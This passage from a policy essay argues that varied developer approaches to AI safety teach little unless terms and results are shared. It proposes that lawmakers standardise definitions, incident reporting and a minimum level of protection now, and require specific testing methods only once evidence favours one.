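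Variation is only useful if somebody can tell which approach worked. If developers define their terms differently and keep their results private, outsiders may learn very little from five experiments. The public also suffers much of the harm when an experiment fails, which is a good reason to allow less freedom where the possible harm is greatest. Lawmakers could therefore standardise definitions, incident reports and a minimum level of protection now, while letting developers choose how to test their models and exceed that minimum. They could require a particular method later, once there is evidence that it works better than the others.
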